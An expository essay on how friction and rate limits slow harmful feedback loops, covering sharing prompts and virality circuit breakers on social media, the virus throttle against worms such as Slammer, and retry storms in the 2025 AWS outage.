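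If nobody learns (ℓ = 0), friction reduces the number of posts but does not improve their average quality. It stops good and bad posts equally often, and the engaging posts that get through are no better than the rest. At f = 0.1 it prevents a tenth of attempted reshares, or 5% of all actions.

With learning, the same small amount of friction raises average quality to about 0.41 if ℓ = 0.5 and to 0.47 if ℓ = 1. A short calculation shows why. Among many new posts, a choice in proportion to quality has an expected quality of

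E[q²]/E[q] = (1/6)/(1/3) = 1/2,

compared with 1/3 for a choice by engagement. The better posts then enter other people's feeds, where users who have learned choose among them again. The loop that used to spread engaging posts now favours good ones.

Raising f above 0.1 does not improve quality further. Users learn after meeting friction once, and at f = 0.1 about 95% of them have met it after 60 actions. After that, friction mostly blocks people who would have chosen well. At f = 1, nobody can reshare anything, so users cannot apply what they have learned.

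The model's main weakness is that learning never wears off. A user who has learned applies the lesson with the same probability, ℓ, forever. The Facebook trial suggests that the effect of a simple reminder fades quickly. If so, a platform would have to interrupt people more often than the model implies. Jahn and colleagues propose quizzes about a platform's own rules, which might be more memorable, and outline a field experiment to test them. The model also assumes that people who have learned can recognise quality, which is often difficult.

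### Friction that starts hours late

A platform can avoid slowing most harmless posts by adding friction only to articles that fact-checkers have found to be false, but checking takes time. In *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform*, Tokita, Aslett and colleagues (2024) simulated the effects of this delay for 37 popular false or misleading articles that had circulated on Twitter. They used follower lists to estimate who could have seen each article, and surveys of people with similar political views to estimate who would probably have believed it.

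The simulated friction made users 75% less likely to retweet a flagged article. Even when it started immediately, it reduced the number of likely believers who saw the article by at most 16.5% on average. Many of the articles first appeared in tweets from accounts with large followings, whose followers could see them without any retweet. The reduction is roughly what one would expect if retweets brought in about 22% of the audience, since 75% of 22% is 16.5%. Making the tweets 75% less likely to appear in feeds reduced exposure by up to 68.2%.

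Both measures work less well when they start late. The average false article reached half of the people likely to believe it within three hours and 61% within six, so even a complete block after six hours could prevent at most 39% of the exposure. The benefit of the strong reduction in visibility fell from at least 60% with a one-hour delay to 25% or less with a delay of more than ten hours. If friction lost its effect at the same rate, it would prevent only about 6% of exposure after that longer delay.

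Tokita and colleagues assumed that everyone who follows an account sees its tweets, which overstates exposure, so their comparison of measures is more informative than the absolute numbers. A prompt on every share avoids the delay of checking the post first, but it doesn't stop people from seeing the original tweet. Platforms can also pause the promotion of a fast-spreading post while someone checks it.

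### Habituation, harmless posts and lost engagement

The evidence on habituation, in which people learn to dismiss a prompt without reading it, is mildly reassuring so far. Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline in the effect over successive trials, and the effect on Twitter did not weaken during the campaigns. But Lin and colleagues used 50 different videos to prevent habituation, and no campaign lasted longer than 22 days. People may habituate more to a comment box that looks the same every time. Twitter ran its comment box for eight weeks and published no figures on whether the effect declined.

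Prompts that only add effort generally burden harmless sharing too. When Twitter introduced the comment prompt, it acknowledged that artists who share their work value retweets and told them they could leave the comment blank, according to Android Central's *Twitter will make it harder to retweet before the U.S. election* (2020). Accuracy prompts affect harmless sharing less. On Facebook, the number of misinformation posts fell by about 3% in the hour after a prompt, while other posts fell by a statistically insignificant 0.6%. In the Twitter trial, other retweets also did not fall significantly, although the proportion of low-quality tweets did not change significantly either.

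A platform could show prompts only to people who have recently shared misinformation, since nearly all the measured benefit came from them. Lin and colleagues concede that people may see this as discriminatory. The platform would also have to identify misinformation, which it can avoid by showing prompts to everyone.

Lost engagement is a serious obstacle to adopting strong friction. A company that earns money from attention has little reason to keep a measure that cuts sharing by a fifth, and removing reshares from feeds also reduced clicks and reactions. Guriev and colleagues point out that platforms are more likely to adopt measures that preserve engagement, and that governments have limited power to intervene. In their account, the US constitution rules out regulating content moderation, and European rules cover only illegal content, which excludes much misinformation. Accuracy prompts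 reduce engagement only slightly, but they take up space that a platform could otherwise sell.

There is still little public evidence on other designs. In a January review, Prosocial Design Network (2025), which assesses research on platform design, rated the evidence for accuracy prompts "convincing". It had only recently learned of Ershov and Morales's work and had not yet seen a study of other types of friction on questionable news articles, although Guriev and colleagues had already tested an extra click. In *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026), Lin suggests that accuracy prompts could have a much larger effect if they reached more people over longer periods. The Twitter trial gives some support for frequent prompts, but a platform would need to run them for months to learn whether people keep paying attention.

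## Pausing the promotion of fast-spreading posts

When a post spreads faster than a set threshold, a virality circuit breaker stops the platform from recommending it until a person has reviewed it. The idea comes from trading halts on stock exchanges. It is meant to avoid two problems with other forms of friction. A prompt on every share interrupts people sharing millions of harmless posts, and friction added only after a fact-check comes after much of the audience has seen the article.

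The breaker pauses the part of the feedback loop that the platform controls, in which its ranking program shows popular posts to more people. Users can still share a post while its promotion is paused.

### Trigger, action, review and release

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, proposed the idea. In August 2020, she and a co-author suggested a specific trigger in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*. They examined the 300 most successful new posts from public Facebook pages within a 12-hour period, on different days, and looked for the point that separated the fastest-spreading posts from the rest. This gave a threshold of 100,000 interactions in 12 hours. About 0.01% of posts from public pages would reach it.

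Proposals differ on what the platform should do next. In Goodman's version, it blocks further sharing and tells anyone who tries to share the post that it is under review, but people can still view it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also recommended circuit breakers that August. In MPR News' *Can circuit breakers stop viral rumors on Facebook, Twitter?* (2020), Erin Simpson, who worked on the think tank's proposal, described a milder form in which the platform limits a topic's reach while it checks disputed information. In either case, reviewers decide whether the post breaks the platform's rules, and the platform then removes the post or lifts the limit.

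The pause matters because a post can keep spreading while reviewers assess it. Suppose review starts at 100,000 interactions and takes three hours, and interactions double every hour. Without a pause, the post reaches 800,000 interactions before reviewers decide. Lowering the trigger to 10,000 would start the review only 3.3 hours earlier, since that is how long a tenfold rise takes at this rate. It would also mean reviewing many more posts.

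### Facebook's trial in 2020

That summer, a video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19 collected 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours before the platforms removed it. Goodman and her co-author argue that their trigger would have stopped it in the first few hours. In September, false rumours that left-wing activists had started wildfires in Oregon swamped emergency dispatchers with calls. MPR News reported that Facebook began removing the posts at least three days after the rumours started, when hundreds of thousands of people had already seen them.

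Facebook was by then testing a "viral content review system". Roberts (2020) reports in *Facebook's new tool to stop fake news is a game changer* that the system's first prominent use came in October, when the company reduced the distribution of a news story about Joe Biden's son Hunter while fact-checkers examined it. A spokesperson also mentioned an audio post about running over protesters, but she gave no data on how often the company used the tool. Nor did she explain why it had failed to slow four false election stories listed by The New York Times, one of which had nearly 3 million views.

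After polling day, Facebook temporarily demoted posts that its systems predicted might be misinformation and limited the distribution of live videos about the election. It selected content by subject and predicted falsehood rather than by how fast it was spreading, so these measures are weak evidence about limits triggered by rapid spread.

The best-known use of the tool, Facebook's demotion of the Hunter Biden story, was a false positive by the company's own account. In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the story had not been Russian disinformation and that Facebook should not have demoted it. He added that Meta no longer demotes posts in the United States while they wait for fact-checkers.

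### A simulation based on election rumours

Without published results from Facebook, the main evidence comes from Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*. They searched 1.04 billion Twitter posts about the 2020 US election for posts on 430 false or misleading stories that analysts had identified at the time. They then picked out events, meaning bursts in which discussion of a story grew quickly and died down. After excluding events that their model fitted poorly and those about Dominion voting software, they had 454 events with about 10.5 million posts.

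The model resembles those for diseases that spread mainly through a few highly infectious people. Here the "superspreaders" are accounts with many followers. Let y(t) be the number of posts in the five-minute interval t, and F(t) the combined number of followers of the accounts that posted them. A hidden quantity v, which the researchers call virality, stands for how visible the story is:

E[y(t)] = exp(α + β·v(t−1))

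v(t) = δ·e^(−λt)·v(t−1) + ln F(t−1).

When an account posts, its followers see the post, which raises virality and leads to more posts. α sets the baseline rate of posting, β sets the effect of virality, and δ and λ make attention fade. The team fitted these values to each event separately, then simulated each event 500 times from its first posts, drawing follower counts from the accounts that had actually posted at each stage.

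In the simulation, a platform can remove all posts about a story or cut v by 10% in every interval from a given time onwards. The second column below shows the median reduction in total posts if the platform acts on every event. The third column is a simple calculation of the reduction if it acts on one event in five, chosen at random.

| Measure | Acting on every event | Acting on one event in five |
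|---|---|---|
| Remove everything after 30 minutes | 93.8% | about 19% |
| Remove everything after four hours | 55.6% | about 11% |
| Cut virality by 10% after four hours | 45.3% | about 9% |

A 10% cut is about four fifths as effective as complete removal at the same time. This is partly because the cut applies again in every interval, so its effect compounds like that of a lower loop gain.

The other reason is that virality, v, depends on the logarithm of the number of followers. If the accounts that posted in the last interval have a million followers between them, they add ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, to v. A 10% cut lowers this to 12.4, the value for about 250,000 followers, so it is like hiding the posts from three quarters of the audience. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also simulated nudges, such as accuracy prompts, by lowering the follower counts themselves. A 10% nudge from the start reduced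 posts by only 26.4%. The circuit breaker result is therefore not the effect of showing posts to 10% fewer people, and nobody has measured how far v would fall if a platform suspended promotion.

The share of events matters so much because a breaker has no effect on stories the platform fails to act on. For the same reason, the breaker contributes little to the study's best-known result, that a modest combination of measures reduces posts by 53.3%. In 5% of cases, the combination cuts virality by 10% after two hours and removes a fifth of those stories completely after four. It also applies a 10% nudge to everyone, keeps existing account bans and bans verified or large accounts after their third misleading story. Even if the breaker had stopped every post in its 5% of events, it would have reduced the total by only about 5% on average, so the nudge and the bans must account for nearly all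 the rest. A more aggressive combination, with breakers in 10% of cases, a 20% nudge and faster responses, reduced posts by 63.0%.

A real circuit breaker would target fast-spreading posts rather than choose events at random, which should make it more effective. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023), a study of Facebook around the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, found that 61 viral posts had drawn 44.8% of all engagement with posts that later disappeared. These viral posts also tended to stay up longer than other removed posts. In the hour before the median removal time, they gained an average of 1,583 engagements, compared with 7.5 for the others. A platform that caught only the few fastest posts could therefore prevent much of this engagement.

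Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not test their predictions on a live platform. Their baseline simulations produced 10.8 million posts, close to the 10.4 million in the events they modelled, but they had fitted the model to those events. They also capped each interval at twice the observed number of posts, because the simulated number occasionally grew out of control. The paper reports that removing 1,504 accounts, which Twitter users could no longer find in early 2021, lowers engagement by 30%, with a credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%. The estimate lies outside its own interval, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. This error doesn't affect the separate results for circuit breakers, but it may affect the results for the combined policy, which includes these bans.

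### A cap of 100 engagements

Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested much lower thresholds in *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts*. They simulated anti-vaccine pages and groups on Facebook over 119 weeks and capped the number of engagements a post could collect without a moderator's approval. The table shows the change in total engagement compared with the same simulation without a cap.

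| Cap per post | Pages, week 60 | Pages, week 119 | Groups, week 60 | Groups, week 119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engagements | −48% | −36% | −6% | −22% |
| 500 engagements | −6% | +4% | +2% | +2% |

A cap of 1,000 did not produce a lasting reduction either. Broniatowski and colleagues concluded that only the cap of 100 worked, but that reviewing every post that reached it would be too burdensome at scale.

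The model's settings largely explain this pattern. Each simulated post gets a number of engagements close to its page's average. At the start, about 28% of pages average more than 100 engagements per post, 3% average more than 500, and none average more than 1,000, so the higher caps affect almost no posts. Real viral posts can far exceed their page's average, but the model has no sharing loop that could produce them, so it probably understates the effect of a high cap. It also treats the cap as permanent, as if moderators never approved any posts, which overstates the benefit of a low cap.

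The same researchers found in Facebook data that after the company began removing vaccine misinformation in November 2020, anti-vaccine groups had 63% fewer posts than forecast but 52% more engagement. They suggest that people who lose access to such posts look for others. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, describe a similar reaction to simulated account bans. Effective bans applied during a simulation reduced low-quality content by less than they had estimated from the finished record, because the remaining users reshared more. A pause may cause less of this reaction than a ban, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues' model leaves it out, so its estimates may be too high.

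The effect of a pause also depends on who spreads the post. *Simulating Strategies for Defense Against Brand-Targeted Online Disinformation* (Boots, 2026) models the spread of a false claim about a company among 1,000 simulated people. In networks of separate communities, the peak share who believed the claim rose from 55% with little algorithmic promotion to 83% with strong promotion. In networks with a few very well-connected accounts, it rose only from 96% to 98%, because those accounts reached nearly everyone without promotion. Boots ran each condition just five times and did not test a pause, but the comparison suggests that a pause helps most where promotion would otherwise carry a rumour from one community to another.

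### Alternatives to a speed threshold

Any threshold for virality is a choice on a continuous scale. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (2025) makes this point about programs that predict which posts will go viral, whose task is very different if "viral" means the top half rather than the top 5%. A platform could avoid choosing a threshold by promoting all new posts less at first. *Learning from Viral Information* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that if a feed gives popularity little weight when an issue first emerges, people contribute more independent information before they start to follow the crowd. The platform can then raise the weight, when popularity has become a better guide to what is true.

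Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, propose a gate, a condition that a post must meet before the platform fully promotes it. X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which means that many predicted likes can make up for few predicted replies. The gate multiplies this sum by a factor between 0 and 1, which falls below 0.5 if the predicted replies and quote tweets miss a threshold. Li and Gao treat replies and quote tweets as signs of thought because they take more effort than likes. The gate works from the moment the system first scores a post and needs no reviewer.

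Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and tested the gate in a simulation based on posts from the 2024 US election. The gate narrowed the gap as intended, by shifting exposure away from tweets that linked to low-credibility websites. But it moved down 38.6% of tweets with high-credibility links, as well as 52.8% of those with low-credibility links. They report no loss of total engagement or of exposure for mainstream content, so many of the tweets with high-credibility links that moved down must have made room for other such tweets. That doesn't help the people who posted the ones that moved down. The credibility labels also describe websites rather than individual claims, and someone could pass the gate by writing posts that provoke angry replies.

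Tessa, Tardelli and colleagues (2026) treat moderation as a correcting loop in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation*. In their simulation of 10,000 users, a moderator measures harmfulness, activity and engagement across the platform and adjusts its actions to keep all three near their targets. For each post it can do nothing, warn the user, demote the post, remove it or ban the user. They tested this during a temporary surge of harmful posts and scored each method by its squared deviations from the targets, so lower scores are better.

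| Method | Score during the surge |
|---|---|
| No moderation | 1.32 |
| Remove posts above a fixed level of harmfulness | 1.26 |
| Remove posts above a level that adapts to the platform's state | 1.27 |
| Choose among five actions, using present, past and changing deviations | 0.65 |

Fixed removal suppressed the harmful posts but scored hardly better than doing nothing, because activity and engagement collapsed and mostly did not recover. An adaptive threshold did not help. The best method did better by choosing among several actions and weighing their downsides, although it intervened about twice as often as fixed removal. Tessa and colleagues assume that the moderator knows how harmful each post is and that the effects on users never fade. They did not test a trigger based on how fast a post spreads, but their results give reason to judge a circuit breaker by its effects on activity and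 engagement as well as by the harmful posts it stops.

### False positives and gaming

Breaking news, emergency warnings and videos of protests spread quickly for good reasons. During the Oregon fires, people needed to know which areas to leave. A trigger based on speed alone would pause a fast-spreading evacuation notice as well as a rumour about arsonists, and a three-hour pause could make the notice useless. A platform could exempt fire services and other official accounts in advance, but that would not protect someone who films police violence at a protest, and the authorities may want to slow that video.

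Nobody has published a count of how many posts above Goodman's trigger would be harmless. On WhatsApp, the fact-checker who worked with Liu and colleagues classified about two thirds of viral items as normal. If the proportion were similar on Facebook, most pauses would be false positives. The harm they did would depend on how quickly reviewers released the posts and how time-sensitive the posts were. An afternoon's delay would matter little for an old joke but would make a call to a demonstration that evening nearly useless.

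Supporters answer the free-speech objection by distinguishing the right to post from a right to promotion. Karen Kornbluh of the German Marshall Fund, another think tank, told Roberts that a circuit breaker denies people only amplification. The difference is real, since followers can still find the post. But on a service where most people read what the ranking program selects, a post that loses promotion can lose most of its audience, and its author may never find out. Facebook's spokesperson said few people would notice when the company used its tool. Political pressure is also likely whenever reviewers handle an election story. After the Hunter Biden decision, Republicans threatened to make it easier to sue Facebook over users' posts.

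Manipulators can also game a fixed threshold. Someone who uploads the same video as 25 separate posts can collect 2 million interactions while each copy stays at 80,000, below the trigger. The anti-vaccine pages and groups that Broniatowski and colleagues studied were already organised enough to do this, since several of them routinely shared the same links within seconds of each other. Counting interactions for all copies together would make this harder, but the platform would have to recognise altered versions and screenshots. Opponents of a genuine post could also use fake accounts to push it over the threshold and have it paused. Goodman and her co-author want platforms to be open about their triggers, which would help outsiders check for abuse but would also show manipulators the exact limit.

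Lost engagement is an obstacle to adopting circuit breakers, as it is with strong friction on sharing, because a circuit breaker pauses the promotion of the posts that attract the most engagement.

### Legal rules in the European Union and Britain

The crisis mechanism in Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the European Commission can then order very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess how their services contribute to the threat and take proportionate measures against it. The platforms choose the measures, which may include changes to recommender systems. A platform could therefore respond with a circuit breaker, but the Act does not require platforms to pause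 fast-spreading posts. An order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more.

Rules that require fast removal can lead to hasty decisions. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) combines removal data from five platforms with a simulation. It concludes that removing illegal posts within a day greatly reduces exposure, but warns that tight deadlines may harm the quality of moderation and freedom of expression. It recommends immediate removal only in obvious cases. Pausing a post's promotion could give reviewers more time to decide the less obvious ones.

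Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, proposed something closer to this in June 2025 under the Online Safety Act. Certain platforms would have to keep a post out of recommendations if it showed signs of containing particular kinds of serious illegal content, until moderators had reviewed it. This would work like a virality circuit breaker, except that suspected illegality would trigger the pause, rather than speed. Platforms could therefore stop an illegal post before it spread, but could keep promoting a false but legal rumour however fast it grew. Ofcom also proposed that platforms prepare protocols for sudden increases in illegal content during a crisis.

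## Limits on new connections to slow computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Each newly infected machine looks for others to infect, which makes the spread a reinforcing loop. A virality circuit breaker can hold back a post for the hours a reviewer needs, but a fast worm can finish spreading within minutes, so a limit on it has to act automatically.

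### How the Slammer worm outran human response

On 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm began attacking computers that ran Microsoft's database software. Ször and Perriot (2003), in *Slamdunk*, noted that its code was only 376 bytes long and that a patch for the flaw it exploited had been available for six months. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 in all, and its traffic alone caused cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

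Many network administrators blocked the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected nearly all vulnerable machines long before the first filters were in place.

A short calculation shows why the loop was so fast. Suppose an infected machine makes s attempts per second, and each has a probability p of finding a vulnerable machine. It then infects s·p new machines per second, and early in the outbreak the number of infected machines doubles every

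ln(2)/(s·p) seconds.

Slammer picked its targets at random from about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, p was about 1 in 57,000. Moore and colleagues estimate that each infected machine made about 4,000 attempts per second early on. At that rate, each would have found a new victim every 14 seconds. The formula gives a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured 8.5 seconds.

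If an infected machine keeps spreading the worm for D seconds before someone cleans or disconnects it, the loop gain is

g = s·p·D.

For Slammer, with D equal to one hour, the gain is about 250. Administrators can shorten D, but they could hardly cut it to the 14 seconds needed to bring the gain down to 1. If each infected machine were limited to one connection attempt per second instead of 4,000, with D still one hour, the gain would be 0.06 and the outbreak would die out.

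### Williamson's virus throttle

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson of HP Labs proposed the virus throttle, a rate limit that applies only to connections to new machines. It was meant to lower s without disturbing ordinary users. An uninfected computer contacts new machines at a low rate and often returns to those it has used recently, while an infected one contacts as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can.

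Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five machines that the computer has recently contacted. Connections to these machines go through immediately.
2. If a destination isn't on the list but the list has a free place, the connection also goes through immediately, and the destination takes that place.
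3. If the list is full, the request joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the first request in the queue, along with any others for the same destination, and that destination replaces the oldest entry on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle removes the oldest entry to make room for one new destination.
4. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

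For new destinations, this is close to a token bucket that gains one token per second and can store only one.

Suppose someone opens a web page that loads material from six machines. Three are already on the list, which has one free place. Four connections go through immediately, and the other two wait in the queue, one for up to a second and the other for up to two.

Now suppose a worm on the same computer tries 400 new addresses per second. The throttle releases one request per second, so the queue grows by about 399 per second and reaches 100 after a quarter of a second. In general, a worm that makes s attempts per second, evenly spaced, fills the queue after

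T = 100/(s − 1) seconds,

and about T connections get out before the throttle stops it. The formula applies only if s is above 1. At lower rates the queue never fills.

The throttle queues excess requests instead of discarding them, so an ordinary user who briefly exceeds the limit loses a second or two. The throttle also uses the queue as evidence of an infection, so it only delays a short burst and reserves the complete stop for a computer that keeps exceeding the limit.

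### Time to detection and delay to users

Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle with Nimda, a worm that had spread widely in 2001, and with a harmless test worm whose speed they could set. They also tested, against Slammer, a version of the throttle for single-packet traffic. *Virus Throttling* (Williamson, Twycross and colleagues, 2003) added results for slower settings of the test worm. The table compares some of these measurements with the formula above.

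| Worm | New connections attempted per second | Time to stop, by the formula | Time to stop, measured | Connections that got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 100 s | 106.1 s | 104 |
| Test worm | 5 | 25 s | 26.5 s | 25 |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.4 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.9 s | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.8 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

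The formula fits the slower worms well. The fastest ones filled the queue sooner than predicted, probably because they sent their requests in bursts. Nimda's speed is also uncertain. Twycross and Williamson give 120 attempts per second in their table and around 200 in their text, while *Virus Throttling* gives 300 to 400, which better fits the measured fill time of a quarter of a second.

The complete stop slows the worm and also limits the total number of attempts an infected machine can make. Even the slowest test worm got only 104 connections out. If each connection had the same chance of finding a victim as one of Slammer's attempts, the machine would infect an average of 0.002 others.

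To measure the effect on users, the HP team throttled all of three people's ordinary connections for two months. Of more than 80,000 connections, 97.8% went through without delay. The longest delay was five seconds and occurred once. The delays totaled about 35 minutes, and the users reported noticing none of them. The queue never held more than five requests, below the threshold of 100. Three users are a small sample, but Twycross and Williamson also ran recorded traffic from HP's internal network through a simulated throttle. In preliminary results, the throttle flagged none of the legitimate traffic as a worm.

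### Why the throttle does not depend on the network's shape

Worms and viruses spread over different kinds of networks. Some try internet addresses at random, while others move through shared administrator accounts or the addresses in people's email. Earlier research suggested protecting the best-connected machines first, which works well if a few machines have far more connections than the rest.

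In 2004, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues examined four real networks in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* and found that protecting the best-connected users or machines first would often fail. To stop an epidemic, defenders would have to protect about 10% of users in a network of email address books and about 87% in a network of people who had recently exchanged email. In the other two networks, which consisted of internet addresses and shared administrator accounts, the machines had so many connections that the strategy would not work at all. A virus writer can also change the network, for example by making a virus search old messages for addresses instead of reading address books.

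Throttling avoids this problem because it limits how fast each machine makes new contacts, regardless of which machines it contacts. Balthrop and colleagues argue that it can work on a network of any shape if normal traffic differs significantly from the worm's. In their example, the Nimda worm tries to contact about 400 new web servers per second, while a normal computer contacts at most about one. A limit of one per second would slow the worm 400-fold without affecting typical users, so a spread that took a day would take more than a year.

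They describe the throttle, without the complete stop that Twycross and Williamson added, as a way to slow an epidemic so that people have time to write and distribute patches. The formula for loop gain gives an estimate of that time. With Slammer's chance of finding a victim and a limit of one attempt per second on every machine, the gain is below 1 if people clean infected machines within about 16 hours on average. If they take longer, the outbreak keeps growing, but its doubling time is about 11 hours instead of seconds.

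Balthrop and colleagues add that rate limits could help with any attack or cascading failure that happens faster than people can respond. But a limit interferes little with normal traffic only if the harmful rate is much higher than the useful one. For web connections, it was 400 times higher.

### Slow worms, unprotected machines and busy programs

A worm that makes slightly less than one new connection per second never fills the queue. It can make more than 80,000 attempts a day, and the throttle will neither delay nor detect it. A worm that guesses addresses at random must give up most of its speed to avoid detection this way. *Virus Throttling* accepts this weakness on the grounds that other defences can deal with slow threats.

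The argument is weaker for a worm that already has its victims' addresses. If every attempt succeeded, p would be 1, and a worm limited to one attempt per second could double every 0.7 seconds. Email viruses come closer to this than random scanners because they find real addresses on the infected machine. The HP team therefore suggested a much tighter limit for email, about one new address every ten minutes, with a longer list of around 20 familiar addresses. Even at that rate, a virus that infected every recipient would double about every seven minutes.

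Partial deployment is a more serious limitation. A throttle protects other computers from the one it runs on, which can still catch the worm, so *Virus Throttling* calls the idea "altruistic". If a share q of machines have throttles and pass nothing on, only 1 − q of them contribute to the spread. The gain falls to (1 − q) times its original value, and the doubling time is divided by the same factor. With throttles on half of all machines, Slammer would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, and with throttles on 90%, every 85 seconds. Bringing a gain of 250 below 1 would require throttles on more than 99.6% of machines.

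The HP team measured the effect of partial deployment by releasing Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines, with ten runs for each level of protection. Without throttles, the worm infected all 16 in about 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the machines made little difference. Twycross and Williamson report that with throttles on three quarters, the worm had infected only about half the machines after 20 minutes and had not reached all of them after 70, but *Virus Throttling* reports that it reached them all in about an hour. With throttles on every machine, the worm did not spread.

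This was a hard test, since Nimda prefers nearby addresses and a single unthrottled machine can keep infecting others for as long as it runs. Partial deployment did more to reduce traffic. Traffic fell by about a quarter when a quarter of the machines had throttles, and by about 90% when three quarters did. That reduction would have helped against a worm like Slammer, which did its damage by congesting networks, even if the number of infections hardly changed.

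The HP team also modelled outbreaks in which antivirus software gradually cleans up infected machines, and concluded that throttles on 50% to 60% of machines could greatly reduce the impact. That is plausible for outbreaks with a low gain. For example, if the gain is 2, throttles on just over half of the machines are enough to bring it below 1.

Some legitimate programs contact many machines quickly, so the throttle treats them like worms. *Virus Throttling* lists network scanners, web crawlers, notification services and the servers that translate website names into addresses. An HP switch manual adds file-sharing programs. An operator can exempt the machines that run these programs, but then the throttle cannot contain a worm that infects one of them.

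Later researchers tried to reduce these false positives by using better signals than the number of new destinations. Jung, Schechter and Berger (2004), in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, proposed a limit based on credits and reported significantly fewer false positives than existing methods. Wong, Bielski and colleagues (2006), in *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms*, compared several limits on real traffic and found that those based on the domain name system, the internet's directory of names and addresses, made substantially fewer errors. Ordinary programs usually look up a machine's name before contacting it, but a worm that picks addresses at random has no name to look up.

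### What became of the technique

HITB's *HP Finds Place for Virus Throttling* (2005) reports that HP offered the throttle for its ProLiant servers and for a series of network switches. The server version came in a $149 add-on, according to CRN's *HP Software Strangles Worms*. A throttle in a switch covers every computer whose traffic passes through it, and a worm on one of those computers cannot simply turn it off, as some viruses had begun to do with security software. But HP's *Virus Throttling (5300xl Switches Only)* explains that the switch version acted only on traffic between separate parts of a network, so a worm could still spread at full speed within one part.

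Microsoft brought a related limit to far more computers in 2004 with Service Pack 2, a major update to Windows XP. According to the documentation quoted in abc.se's *Nätverksproblem med Windows XP SP2*, Windows would allow only a limited number of unfinished outgoing connection attempts at once and release the rest from a queue at a fixed rate. The limit, which was ten, counted unanswered attempts instead of new destinations. This also singles out a worm that scans random addresses, because most of those addresses never answer. The limit would not have slowed Slammer, which sent single packets without opening a connection.

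The same update turned on the Windows firewall by default. The firewall blocks unsolicited incoming connections, so, unlike a throttle, it protects the computer it runs on. Microsoft's *Part 2* says this setting would have greatly reduced the impact of the MSBlaster worm, even on computers without the latest patches.

Microsoft later turned the connection limit off by default in the second service packs for Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008, although administrators could turn it back on, according to its *How to enable the half-open TCP connections limit in Windows Vista* (2009). SpeedGuide, a website about internet connections, attributes the change to compatibility with applications.

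## Retry limits and failover limits in the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, a software fault made the database service DynamoDB unreachable in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Engineers repaired the fault in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted almost 12 hours longer, largely because the recovery overloaded other parts of the cloud.

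Cloud operators need limits on how often programs repeat requests and on how much capacity an automatic safety system may remove. A virus throttle, which slows the spread of a worm, limits only new contacts, so it would not stop a program that keeps sending the same request to the same overloaded server.

### Why an overload can outlast its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for cases where a trigger, such as a surge of requests, overloads a system and the system's own reactions keep it overloaded after the trigger has gone. The most common example is a retry storm, in which repeated requests keep a server from catching up.

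*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a server that can handle 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Requests start to fail, the senders retry them, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400.

The doubling is surprising, because at first the server is only 100 requests per second short. Suppose each sender tries once more after a failure, and the server immediately refuses whatever it can't handle. If it refuses a share p of all requests, the load is 700·(1+p), and the server accepts

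700·(1+p)·(1−p) = 600.

This gives a p of about 0.38 and a load of about 965. The system would recover as soon as the interference ended, since 965 is below 1,000.

The load reaches 1,400 only if the excess requests wait in a queue. Suppose senders wait one second for an answer. The queue grows by 100 requests per second, so after six seconds it holds 600 requests, a full second's work. From then on, every new request waits too long, so its sender repeats it. The server is just as busy, but it is answering requests whose senders have stopped waiting. Marc Brooker, an engineer at AWS, calls this state "Up, but down" (Brooker, in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*).

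With 700 new requests per second, the server can therefore remain healthy with a short queue or overloaded with a long one. To be sure of ending the overload without adding capacity, operators have to reduce new requests to below 500 per second, so that the server could handle twice as many. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a metastable failure cannot occur if retries can multiply the load by at most w and the normal load is below the capacity divided by w. If overload can also reduce capacity, w has to include that reduction. A limit of two retries gives w = 3, so the normal load has to stay below a third of capacity, while no load is safe if retries are unlimited.

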